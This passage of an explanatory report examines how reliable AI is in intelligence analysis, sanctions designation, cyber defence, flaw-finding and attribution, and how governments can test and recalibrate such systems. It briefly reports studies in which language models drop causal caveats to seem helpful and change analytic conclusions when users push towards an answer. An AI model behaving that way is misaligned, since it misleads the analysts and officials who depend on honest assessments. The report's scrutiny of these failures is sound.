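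The experiments therefore support Pfaff's warning that analysts may give AI too much weight, but they do not show that analysts usually do. No experiment gave working intelligence analysts wrong advice from a language model. Of the participants who did receive wrong advice, the cadets were the most similar to working analysts, and they followed it less often than the public did.

### The cost of ignoring good advice

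Senior officials may be more inclined to distrust AI. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise in which 16 senior British officials were given intelligence about a threat to an election, produced by a fictional AI system. The officials scrutinised its output much more than they would other intelligence. They were more willing to believe that AI could detect an event than that it could explain the cause, and they wanted confirmation from sources that people could interpret.

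That caution is sensible for an untested system but would be harmful if officials applied it to a good one. The study, which Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ commissioned, argues that declining to use AI could breach the British standard that assessments be comprehensive, because analysts would miss patterns in data they had no time to read. It cites a projection by Deloitte, a consultancy, that AI could save an analyst more than 45 days a year.

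Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women in which AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and cut the workload of reading scans by 44 percent. A clinic that refused to use such a system would presumably miss some of those cancers.

People can also gain little from a good system. In a randomised trial of GPT-4, physicians with access to the model scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 percent. The model alone scored 92 percent. Some physicians may have rejected good answers, and others may have given the model too little information about the case to get one.

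Military crews have trusted automated systems both too little and too much. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn blame the accidents partly on an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. Telling crews to trust machines less might have helped in 2003, but it would not have made the 1988 disaster less likely.

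### From the model to the minister

The British officials could be sceptical because they knew the intelligence came from AI. A minister who reads a finished report may not know this. In the following hypothetical example, each person only shortens the previous version, and nobody lies.

| Stage | Wording | What has been lost |
|---|---|---|
| Model | "There is a 65 percent chance that Larkmoor acts for the exchange house. The link rests on one informant, and the shipping records are incomplete." | |
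| Analyst | "Larkmoor is likely acting for the exchange house. Our confidence is low because the link rests on one informant." | The number, the gap in the shipping records and the use of AI |
| Briefer | "Larkmoor is probably a front for an exchange house in Tehran." | The single informant and the low confidence |
| Minister | "Iran is moving its oil money through Larkmoor." | The probability, and the difference between an exchange house and the Iranian state |

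Caveats can disappear even earlier. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes language models dropping their caution about cause and effect when users ask for practical help. It warns that an organisation that adopts these fluent proposals without checking them could base a series of interventions on a false assumption. If the model leaves out the informant, the analyst may never know that the link was weak.

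Some of the information lost at later stages is left out deliberately. Hughes and colleagues propose that analysts receive a model's detailed error rates and information about its training data, reduce these to measures of its accuracy and past consistency, and combine the two into a single rating of statistical confidence. That rating would help determine the report's probability word and statement of analytic confidence. Ministers have little time, and one participant in the study thought a report had failed if its reader needed any skill to interpret it. The Covid-19 inquiry heard that Boris Johnson, the prime minister during the pandemic, had struggled with statistics and graphs.

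A single rating doesn't show weaknesses that matter only in some cases. The fuzzy matcher in Huyut's test, for instance, did much worse on respelled Arabic names than on exact spellings, so its average score would mislead a minister whose case depended on an Arabic name. Hughes and colleagues suggest keeping the technical detail available on request and offering ministers an expert briefing before major decisions, but a minister has to suspect a problem before asking for the detail.

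Participants in the British study generally thought that in most finished reports, analysts need only disclose that they used AI. Even that disclosure would have helped readers of the false report on the Chinese ship.

### Two agencies, one model

Officials normally gain confidence when two agencies reach the same conclusion, but the second conclusion adds little if both agencies gave the same file to the same model. Suppose a model labels 80 percent of real front companies and 20 percent of honest companies as fronts. If the chance that Larkmoor is a front is 50 percent before anyone consults the model, one positive answer raises it to 80 percent. A second positive answer from an equally accurate but independent method would raise it further.

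(0.8 × 0.8) ÷ (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94

If the second agency only repeated the first one's analysis, the chance is still 80 percent. An official who assumes the two agencies' reports are independent would expect about 6 of 100 such companies to be honest, when 20 would be.

The agencies can also mistake each other's AI output for independent confirmation. One agency's AI-assisted report on Larkmoor enters a shared database, where another agency's model finds it and cites it as evidence. Hughes and colleagues warn that errors can build up when one model's output becomes another's input, and that a biased model can become more confident if it influences which data people collect next. The officials in their exercise wanted other sources to confirm AI findings, but this protects them only if they can tell which of those sources also relied on AI.

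Pfaff recommends using several models. This helps only if the models make different mistakes, but those in the CSIS test shared a bias. Analysts may also push different models towards the same answer. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested fourteen leading models and found that the models that were most accurate under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change their conclusions when pushed towards a particular result. If two analysts both suspect Larkmoor and phrase their questions accordingly, two different models could give them the same wrong answer.

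A report can reduce the risk by listing the original evidence behind each judgement. If both agencies' reports trace back to the same informant, the official has one source, no matter how many models and analysts have processed the information.

### Which remedies work?

Telling people promptly when the AI was wrong had the largest effect in these experiments. The unreliable model in the study by Jones and colleagues persuaded people less than half as often when they learned the correct answers. Intelligence agencies can rarely give such feedback on live cases, but they could have analysts practise on old cases with known outcomes.

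**Stating confidence.** *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues on an AI search engine for medical questions. When the engine used first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear" had a weaker effect.

People can respond to a confidence label even when it is misleading. The cadets at West Point switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But both kinds of adviser were wrong about equally often in the experiment, so the label changed the cadets' behaviour without giving them useful information.

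**Showing sources and reasoning.** In another experiment on the list, people relied less on wrong answers when the system showed its sources, but explanations made them rely more on the system whether it was right or wrong. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants who saw the AI's reasoning trusted it more but made less use of relevant facts that only they knew. An analyst who remembers that Larkmoor's informant has lied before might give that memory too little weight after reading a persuasive explanation.

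The evidence is mixed on a popular safeguard, asking people for their own view before showing them the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues found that making people think before they accepted an AI's nutrition advice reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, although participants disliked the designs that worked best. In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, people tried to spot deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings. AI advice helped them equally whether it came after their first judgement or alongside it. The cadets and the public also answered before they saw any advice, and some still switched to wrong answers. Even so, a written first view gives reviewers a record of what the analyst thought before seeing the AI's advice.

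**Training.** The cadets had more education in AI than the public and followed wrong advice less often, but they were also better at the task, and the two surveys were three years apart. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a stricter test, a trial that compared physicians who received some erroneous AI advice with others who received error-free advice. According to Sánchez, the errors misled physicians despite their training. Training may still help people benefit from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites work suggesting that language models help physicians more when combined with training in AI.

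**Time to check.** People in the nine-country study were about 3 percentage points more likely to switch in the harder rounds, which gave them less time but also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown. A legal requirement for human review would achieve little if the reviewer had no time to open the source. But Hughes and colleagues warn that checking everything by hand could use up the time that AI saves. An analyst could read the informant's report on Larkmoor in a few minutes, but rereading all two hundred pages of bank reports would defeat the purpose of the summary.

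## How reliable is AI in cyber defence and in tracing attacks?

Cyber defenders also have more to check than they have time for. Governments use AI to spot intruders in their networks and to find flaws in software before attackers do. AI can also help with attribution, or identifying who carried out a cyberattack. An attribution can lead to sanctions, so a mistake can put the wrong person on the same sanctions list as Larkmoor.

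| Task | What the system receives | What it produces | When a false positive comes to light | When a false negative comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting intrusions | Records of network activity | Unusual events for an analyst to check | Usually within hours or days | Perhaps months later, or never |
| Finding and ranking flaws | Program code | A suspected flaw and a severity rating | When someone tries to reproduce the flaw | When another researcher or an attacker finds it |
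| Attribution | Malicious code, server records, intelligence reports | A likely culprit | Perhaps years later, or never | Perhaps years later, or never |

### Spotting intruders

Suppose an OFAC investigator's account opens Larkmoor's file at three in the morning from Singapore. A hacker may have stolen the password, or the investigator may be travelling. Detection software often uses unsupervised machine learning, which learns the usual patterns from unlabelled records and flags departures from them. It can catch new kinds of attack because nobody has to describe them in advance. But unusual activity is often innocent, and an intruder who was already inside when the software learned the patterns may look normal.

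The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed seven AI uses in December 2024. Its operations centre was already using AI to detect anomalies in the terabytes of records that sensors at civilian agencies produce each day. Analysts see the results alongside alerts from rule-based software and decide what to investigate. Two other tools were at the earliest stage of development. One would do a similar job for privately run infrastructure, such as power networks, and the other would help analysts understand malicious code.

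The list gives no detection or false alarm rate for any of these tools. As in sanctions screening, most alerts may be false even if the software seldom errs, because intrusions are so rare among ordinary network events. The list is also out of date, since CISA's parent department, DHS, published a newer inventory in January 2026, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). GAO had found an earlier version inaccurate on cybersecurity.

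One CISA tool gives a "confidence score" to threat information that companies and agencies share, such as the address of a suspicious server. It uses a decision tree, a series of questions such as whether CISA's analysts have seen or verified the technical details before. The score reflects how reliable and complete the submission is. Like the rating in OFAC's name search, it is not a probability. Information about a genuinely new attack could score low because nobody would have seen the details before.

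Rob Joyce, then the NSA's cybersecurity director, said in January 2024 that machine learning had helped to expose Chinese hackers in American infrastructure, because the accounts they used did not behave like those of normal staff. He did not say how many accounts the software flagged by mistake.

The Treasury's Project Fortress helps banks and other financial firms defend themselves. Its Automated Threat Information Feed sends them government information about cyber threats, and its T-Suite lets government analysts work securely with industry staff who hold security clearances. The Treasury does not mention AI in its account of Fortress or give a detection rate. A bank might use its own AI to search its network for a server named in the feed. If the government had named the wrong server, every bank that trusted the feed could block the same innocent business.

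### Twice as many recorded flaws

Most publicly known software flaws receive an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November, while another count stood at 97,664 the next morning. The total for all of 2025 was 48,150. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI. But part of the growth may be administrative, because the catalogue's managers have let more organisations issue entries, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard.

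Attackers use few of these flaws. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4 percent and finds it stable. Cisco's research unit Talos reports that recorded flaws rose 105 percent in a year, while additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws rose 37 percent (cited in Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Those figures imply that the exploited share fell by about a third. The two companies use different lists of exploited flaws, so both could be right about their own data.

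Microsoft's October release of security fixes had 1,415 entries, up from about 100 a month before June. Attackers had already exploited one of the flaws, and may find uses for more of them later. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code.

### Anthropic's ledger

The fullest public record of AI flaw-finding is Anthropic's (2026) dashboard and ledger of flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. Much of this work belongs to Project Glasswing, which began in April and gives outside organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos model to find such flaws.

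| Count on 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only 17 percent of the candidates. The reviewed findings were probably not a random sample, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that look severe, according to an analysis by the software security company Echo in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

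Maintainers received 3,225 of the reported findings directly, without the outside check, and Anthropic warns that these may contain false positives. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, had assessed 25 of 34 such reports by November. He rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). One project is too few to establish a general error rate, but these results suggest that the 94.2 percent figure does not apply to unchecked reports.

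The ledger marks only 217 findings as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The dashboard's count of 629 fixes includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Maintainers have fixed about 4 percent of the findings they received if the ledger's count is used, and about 12 percent if the dashboard's is used.

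The choice of count also changes the trend. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes in the ledger between September and November and called the numbers "damning". Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard showed 421 patched findings in September, so by that measure maintainers have fixed another 208 since then. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws and so competes for the same customers' attention. Neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products.

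Even a 12 percent fix rate leaves most of the reported flaws open. Anthropic blames a shortage of people to check findings and write patches, and has confirmed some flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report. Duplicates add to the work, and in November Anthropic lowered its total of reported findings after discovering that many repeated others. Cornelißen's own, much smaller project checks every finding before reporting it, and he says maintainers have fixed 80 percent of its 120 findings. Checking first moves that work from the maintainers to the finder without removing it.

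### Real flaws that can wait

When a firm confirms a flaw, it establishes only that the flaw exists. An agency deciding what to patch also needs to know whether an attacker could reach the flaw, what damage would follow, and whether anyone is trying to exploit it. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive even if the maintainer already knew about it or doesn't plan to fix it, for example because the faulty code normally never runs.

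Claude's severity ratings have been too high. Among the findings in the September ledger that had ratings from both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. In an earlier comparison of 27 flaws with CVE entries, Mythos had rated eight critical, and only one of those kept that rating after outside review. For Temporal Server, a program that coordinates other software, the maintainers lowered a rating from critical to low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A model that reads only the code cannot easily determine who holds such credentials.

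AI can find serious flaws. Claude found 22 in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity, according to Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*.

Even accurate severity ratings are not enough to decide which flaws to patch first. Suppose an agency has 1,000 unpatched flaws, attackers will use 14 of them, and staff can patch 100 this week. If Claude's ratings put 915 in the top group, including all 14, patching a random 100 from that group would fix one or two of the 14. With the maintainers' stricter ratings, the top group would shrink to 513, and the same effort would fix about three. The agency would do better to start with flaws that attackers are already using and with machines reachable from the internet. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends weighing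 exploitation, exposure and the importance of the affected system.

CISA's list of exploited flaws helps with this, but it has false negatives too. In November, VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a medical records system, and recorded attacks on eight of the software's flaws. None of the eight was on CISA's list in early December, according to *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026).

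VulnCheck also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws with CVE entries that it credits to Anthropic. That is weak evidence that the other 440 were unimportant, because the count of exploited flaws leaves out any dangerous flaw that maintainers fixed before attackers learned of it.

### When a patch takes down the network

The NSA's internal network, which staff use to share classified information, was disrupted for three days from 17 November 2026. The agency had been patching PHP, a common programming language. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the patching had caused some systems to "not come back up when you patch them as expected" (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). The agency staggered staff arrivals and temporarily closed its headquarters to most employees, though a source said classified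 national security work continued.

Clayton saw no signs of a cyberattack. Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that it was still unknown on the second day whether AI had found the flaw. The outage therefore shows that patching carries a risk, but it cannot be counted as harm from using AI to find flaws.

AI does increase that risk indirectly by giving agencies more flaws to patch. If an agency installs 1,000 patches in a hurry and one in 100 takes down a system, it will suffer ten outages. It will also close the 14 flaws that attackers will use, though they would never have used some of those against that agency. Testing each patch on a spare machine would prevent many of the outages, but the delay would give attackers more time. They were exploiting some of the OpenEMR flaws within a day of their CVE entries.

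Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for critical and high-severity flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). If a less serious flaw were mistakenly given one of those ratings, maintainers would have to rush a patch that could have waited.

In late 2025, CISA planned to try automated patching on low-risk systems and to use AI to identify important flaws, according to CDO Magazine's *CISA to Broaden AI Deployment for Faster Cyber Defense* (2025). Starting with low-risk systems limits the damage from a bad patch, but the results may not carry over to a network like the NSA's, where more systems depend on one another.

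### Who carried out the attack?

Suppose hackers copy a bank's records of Larkmoor's payments. Investigators start with the technical traces. The malicious code resembles a tool that an Iranian group once used, the hackers rented a server from that group's usual supplier, and they were active during Tehran office hours. Each trace has another possible explanation, since hackers share tools, suppliers have many customers, and other countries have similar office hours.

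The investigators then look for intelligence, such as an intercepted message in which someone discusses the break-in before it becomes public. They also consider motive, which proves little on its own because several parties could have one. Iran and Larkmoor's owner would both like to know which of Iran's front companies the bank has noticed, and a criminal might want the records for blackmail.

AI helps most with the technical traces an attack leaves. It can compare a piece of code with thousands of earlier samples, group servers set up in the same way, and translate stolen messages. CISA's planned tool for malicious code would help identify the servers that control the code. AI helps less with motive, because it has the same few facts as the analyst, and it can assess intercepted communications only if it has access to them.

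Published accuracy figures usually concern code alone. In 2017 Rosenberg, Sicard and David reported in *DeepAPT* that a neural network assigned 94.6 percent of 1,000 samples to the right country, choosing only between China and Russia. Real investigators must consider many countries, criminals, and previously unknown groups. Governments also seldom admit to attacks, so such tests largely rely on earlier attributions as the correct answers, and these can be wrong, just as past designations can.

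### False clues

Hackers sometimes plant evidence to implicate someone else. Malware disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, and part of the malware file matched a tool of North Korea's Lazarus group. About a month later, the security company Kaspersky showed that this part did not fit the rest of the file, so someone had probably forged it. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

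A model that looks for resemblances would give weight to this kind of clue. Suppose investigators initially think North Korea and Russia are equally likely to be responsible. Suppose also that 60 percent of the North Korean attacks in the model's past cases contained such a match, compared with 5 percent of the Russian ones.

60 ÷ (60 + 5) = 92 percent for North Korea

If Russian hackers now plant the match in 40 percent of their attacks, the right figure is much lower.

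60 ÷ (60 + 40) = 60 percent

The model will keep outputting 92 percent until someone gives it cases in which investigators exposed the forgery. Other traces can help only if the hackers did not plant those too.

Generative AI also makes some genuine clues less useful. Clumsy English used to suggest that a job applicant was not who he claimed to be. According to a law firm's alert, *AI and Cyber-Enabled Tools Are Changing Sanctions Compliance Risks* (Shaheen, Connor and colleagues, 2026), North Korean agents have used AI tools, stolen identities and intermediaries to get remote technology jobs at American companies. The alert warns that AI helps such people write fluently and hide the signs that would once have raised suspicion.

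### From attribution to sanctions

OFAC's main cyber sanctions programme dates from a 2015 executive order and lets it designate people responsible for significant malicious cyber activity from abroad, as well as those who materially support it. In January 2025, OFAC designated Yin Kecheng, a hacker based in Shanghai, over a breach of the Treasury's own network. The announcement also linked him to China's Ministry of State Security, and gave no level of confidence for either claim.

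A designation of this kind has to link a particular person to the attack, not only a hacking group. If investigators are 90 percent sure that a group carried out an attack, and 80 percent sure that a particular man worked on it if the group did, the chance that both are true is 72 percent. That could well satisfy OFAC's "reason to believe" standard. But the sanctions list doesn't show how likely it is that he was involved, and a bank that finds him among its customers must freeze his money whether the evidence was conclusive or not.

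Sanctions on people who support hackers may depend less on analysing code than sanctions on the hackers themselves. In March 2026, OFAC designated six people and two companies for helping to run the North Korean job schemes from several countries, including Vietnam, Laos and Spain. Payroll records, bank transfers and company registrations can connect such helpers to a scheme even if investigators never learn who was using the computer. This evidence has the same weaknesses as Larkmoor's file, such as false names and hidden owners.

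The European Union, which has had its own cyber sanctions since 2019, formally separates sanctioning a person from blaming a state. Its governments can therefore sanction a hacker without agreeing on who gave the orders. This leaves them with one less uncertain judgement to make, but they still have to identify the right hacker.

The United States and Britain acted together in October 2025 against the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that OFAC accuses of running online scam centres. Allies that share their evidence before a joint action do not independently confirm each other's findings, just as two agencies that rely on the same model do not. A designation can also feed back into the software that helped produce it. If researchers use the sanctions list to label old malware samples, the next attribution model will learn OFAC's 72 percent judgement as a certainty. If OFAC later removed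 the man from its list, his bank would release the money, but the labels would stay until someone corrected them.

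## How can a government test and correct these systems?

Developers normally test an AI system by comparing its answers with known ones and counting the mistakes. This works well for a bank's name matching but poorly for Larkmoor, because nobody may ever learn who controls the company. An agency can still measure a lot, but it has to collect new answers instead of relying on the ones in its files.

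### Why old files are a poor answer key

The clearest recent example comes from insurance. In *Beyond Defensive Reporting*, Goldar, Sandve and Jullum (2026) trained models on data from Fremtind, a large Norwegian insurer, to find claims that the company later reported for suspected money laundering. For instance, someone might insure a stolen car, report it damaged and collect clean money. The data held 148 reported claims and about 2.5 million that counted as legitimate. But Fremtind settles 99.9 percent of claims without investigating them, so most of the claims counted as legitimate were never checked.

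The best model put nearly two-thirds of the laundering claims among the 2 to 6 percent it ranked most suspicious. A random ranking would have put about 4 percent of them there. The model's ranking is useful to an insurer with few investigators, but the result covers only the laundering that Fremtind had already found. If another 148 laundering claims went unnoticed and the model ranked those no better than chance, it would catch only about a third of all 296. The test would also count any unnoticed laundering claim that the model ranked highly as a false alarm, even though the model was correct.

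The laundering labels are uncertain too. Each one records the insurer's decision to refuse a claim and report the customer, and public court records contain no prosecution for money laundering in any of these cases. The test gives the same weight to a case where a car's electronic systems contained the chassis number of a stolen vehicle as to one where the suspicion of laundering rested mainly on a customer's income looking too low for the goods claimed.

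A sanctions list used as an answer key has the same defect. If 10 of 100 designated companies are innocent, a system that classifies every company correctly will score 90 percent, while one that repeats OFAC's mistakes will score 100 percent.

Statisticians call part of this problem "selective labels", meaning that an outcome is seen only if an official makes a particular decision. A court that denies someone bail, for example, never learns whether that person would have reoffended. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may be too high in the cases that matter most. It considers every outcome the missing cases could have had.

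In the earlier example of 100 companies that a model rated 80 percent likely to be fronts, investigators pursued 40 and found that 34 were fronts. The total could therefore be anywhere from 34 to 94. If they then investigated a random 30 of the other 60 and found 13 fronts, they could estimate that 26 of those 60 are fronts, which would bring the total to 60. They would learn more from this random sample than from pursuing another 30 suspicious companies.

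Investigators will not be able to resolve some cases. Medicine has a similar problem, because a treatment decision can prevent doctors from learning whether a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) handles this by scoring the model against actual outcomes where they exist and against expert judgements where they don't.

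For Larkmoor, an agency could ask three analysts to judge the full file without seeing the model's answer. If the model agreed with them, the agency would learn that it reaches the same conclusions as experts, which is useful but doesn't show that those conclusions are correct. Goldar and colleagues cite research that compared assessments of laundering risk with court outcomes and found that experienced professionals did no better than novices. If an agency averaged scores for agreement with experts and scores for correctness into one accuracy figure, it would hide how much of that figure rested on opinion.

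### Collecting new answers

The simplest precaution is to ask about events after the model's training ended. On 1 January, analysts might write 200 questions such as "Will this tanker call at a Chinese port by 30 June?" and record the model's answers. Forecasting tournaments already work this way.

Testers need a different version of the same test for hidden facts. Suppose police seize an exchange house's ledger in October that names 50 front companies. Testers can give a model trained before October the files on those companies as they stood in September, mixed with files on companies they know to be honest. They have to remove anything added later, including clues such as a folder called "confirmed". The test will probably overstate the system's accuracy, because investigators tend to solve the easier cases.

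In a silent trial, the system and human analysts work on the same live cases, but the analysts don't see the system's answers, so those answers can't influence the judgements testers compare them with. After six months, say, the testers compare the two sets of answers, and another analyst examines the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the system. This comparison doesn't reveal mistakes that both the system and the analysts made. The agency also has to decide beforehand who will disclose the system's output if it flags something urgent, such as a planned attack.

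A silent trial can show roughly how many front companies both the analysts and the model missed. Suppose the analysts find 60 real fronts and the model finds 50, with 30 on both lists. The analysts found 30 of the model's 50, or 60 percent. If they also found 60 percent of all fronts, there are 100 in total. The two lists contain 80 different companies, so about 20 are on neither. This method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a company more likely to be on the other. In practice, the analysts and the model will both find the companies that hide their ties carelessly, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of missed companies too low.

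Testers can also plant invented cases, so they know the correct answers in advance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has assessed the sanctions controls of more than 150 firms since February 2022, according to *FCA Sanctions Screening Findings 2026* (2026), a blog post by AML Analytics, which sells sanctions testing. The trade publication A-Team Insight reports that at some firms, one-word names, names containing digits and names that exceeded a character limit raised no alert. A bank could not have found these gaps by reviewing its own alerts.

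An intelligence agency could plant an innocent cargo manifest that lists forty vacuum pumps for a pistachio packer, then check whether the chatbot reports a weapons programme and whether the analyst catches the mistake. The agency should plant guilty cases that look innocent as well as innocent ones that look guilty, because a system that flagged everything would pass a test containing only guilty cases. It must also remove the planted files afterwards so that another agency's model doesn't cite them as real intelligence.

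Planted cases can only test for tricks that the tester has thought of. The Financial Conduct Authority has similarly recognised that firms could tune their systems to patterns in artificial money-laundering test data without getting better at detecting crime in general, as A-Team Insight describes. Testers can make such tuning harder by changing the cases each time and keeping the new ones secret, but they still won't know how often real evaders use methods missing from the test.

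### How many cleared cases to check

The most informative and most expensive test is to pick companies at random from those a system has cleared in ordinary use and examine them as if it had flagged them. Investigators have to do this to learn how many front companies the system clears.

Suppose they check 300 cleared companies and find no fronts. If 1 percent of all the cleared companies were fronts, the chance of finding none in 300 checks would be about 5 percent.

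0.99^300 = 0.049

At the usual 95 percent confidence level, 300 checks that find no errors therefore rule out error rates above about 1 percent, but not lower rates. The highest error rate that the checks can't rule out is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks. The table applies this calculation to the 98,911 companies that the hypothetical system in the first section did not flag.

| Random checks, all clean | Highest error rate not ruled out | Fronts that could remain among 98,911 cleared companies |
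|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | About 9,400 |
| 300 | 1% | About 980 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 100 |

A system with a 1 percent error rate can still miss most fronts, because the rate is a share of all cleared companies, and nearly all of those are innocent. The system in that example caught 90 fronts. If it had missed 980 others, its recall would be about 8 percent, and 300 random checks of cleared companies that found no fronts could not rule that out. It actually missed only 10, so 300 random checks would have had about a 3 percent chance of finding even one. At two working days per check, 300 checks would take one investigator nearly three years.

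Investigators can find more missed fronts with the same number of checks by concentrating on companies that the system almost flagged. If the 2,000 companies just below the threshold include 8 of the 10 missed fronts, 300 random checks within that group have a 73 percent chance of finding at least one. Each front found there represents about seven in the group, because investigators checked about one company in seven. They still need to check some low-scoring companies, because a well-disguised front would score low.

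The calculation also holds only if investigators recognise every front company they check. If they recognise only half, 300 checks that find no fronts cannot rule out an error rate of 2 percent. If many of the 300 companies used the same registration agent, the checks would provide less information than checks on 300 unrelated companies.

### What a wrong probability costs

If a system gives probabilities, the agency should log each one before anyone acts on it, along with the exact question, the date, the model's version and the information it had. Outcomes may take years, and by then nobody will be able to reconstruct what the model would have answered. Scoring also takes time because it requires many known outcomes. With 100 resolved judgements that were each given an 80 percent probability, the observed success rate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. With 400,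 the margin falls to about 4.

Miscalibration causes harm when it changes a decision. Suppose officials decide that acting against an innocent company is four times as bad as failing to act against a guilty one. Assign those errors losses of 4 and 1, and let *p* be the probability that Larkmoor is guilty. The expected loss is 4 × (1 − *p*) from acting and *p* from not acting. The two are equal when *p* is 80 percent, so officials should act only above that.

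Now suppose the model gives Larkmoor an 85 percent chance of being guilty, but only 60 percent of the companies it rates at 85 percent turn out to be guilty.

| | Expected loss if 85% were correct | Expected loss at the true rate of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 | 0.40 × 4 = 1.60 |
| Do not act | 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 | 0.60 × 1 = 0.60 |

Officials who trust the model will act, expecting a loss of 0.6. Their real expected loss is 1.6, compared with 0.6 if they did nothing. If the model had given a probability of 75 percent, it would still have been overconfident, but officials would have correctly chosen not to act. An agency with limited time should therefore check calibration most carefully around the probability at which its decisions change.

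The four-to-one ratio is a policy judgement, and testing the software cannot determine it. A minister who thought both mistakes equally bad would act at anything above 50 percent, so the error between 85 and 60 percent would not change the decision. Officials can often investigate further instead, which would be better than either acting or dropping the case if it settled the question at a cost below 0.6.

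### Correcting the number

Recalibration is the easiest repair. The agency checks past cases that the model rated at about 85 percent, and if only 60 percent were guilty, it treats future ratings of 85 percent as 60 percent. If there are few cases at each level, it can fit one correction to the whole scale. A common method converts each probability to the logarithm of its odds and divides that by a constant. The constant that turns 85 percent into 60 percent would turn 95 percent into 67 percent, so Larkmoor's raw score would have to be well above 95 percent before anyone acted.

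Recalibration works only if the model errs on new cases in the same way it did on old ones. If the agency uses only cases that investigators chose to pursue, it may adjust the model's probabilities in the wrong direction. In the example with 100 companies, an agency using only the 40 that investigators pursued would raise the model's 80 percent to 85, when the right figure was 60. Recalibration also does not help the model tell guilty companies from innocent ones, because it leaves their ranking unchanged.

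A government can also let the system decline to answer some cases. Suppose the system is right in 85 of 100 cases. If it answers only the 60 in which it is most confident and gets 57 right, its accuracy on those is 95 percent, and analysts receive the other 40. The system would have been right in 28 of those 40 (70 percent), so the analysts get the harder cases. A vendor who quotes the 95 percent should also have to say how many cases the system declined.

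Passing doubtful cases to a person works only if the system is less confident when it is wrong. The language models that Allen and Hatfield tested on sanctions names gave few scores in the middle of the scale, which leaves few doubtful cases to pass on. An agency also needs a rule that sends a file to a person when the system gives no answer. If the payment goes through instead, declining to answer has the same effect as clearing Larkmoor.

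### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the 1990s, replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers large enough to contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent of the time. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) stresses that the method builds on an existing model's predictions. A poor model therefore produces large sets that rule out little.

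Suppose a model divides its probability among three explanations for a company: a front for Iran, a private smuggling business or an honest trader.

1. Testers collect 1,000 solved cases that the model has not seen, and note the probability it gave to the correct explanation in each.
2. They find the cut-off that about 900 of those probabilities reach. Say it is 15 percent.
3. For a new company, the system keeps every explanation to which the model gives at least 15 percent.

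If the model estimates a 55 percent chance that Larkmoor is a front, a 35 percent chance that it is a smuggler and a 10 percent chance that it is an honest trader, the system returns "front or smuggler". An agency could let software handle cases where the system returns only one explanation and send the rest to an analyst.

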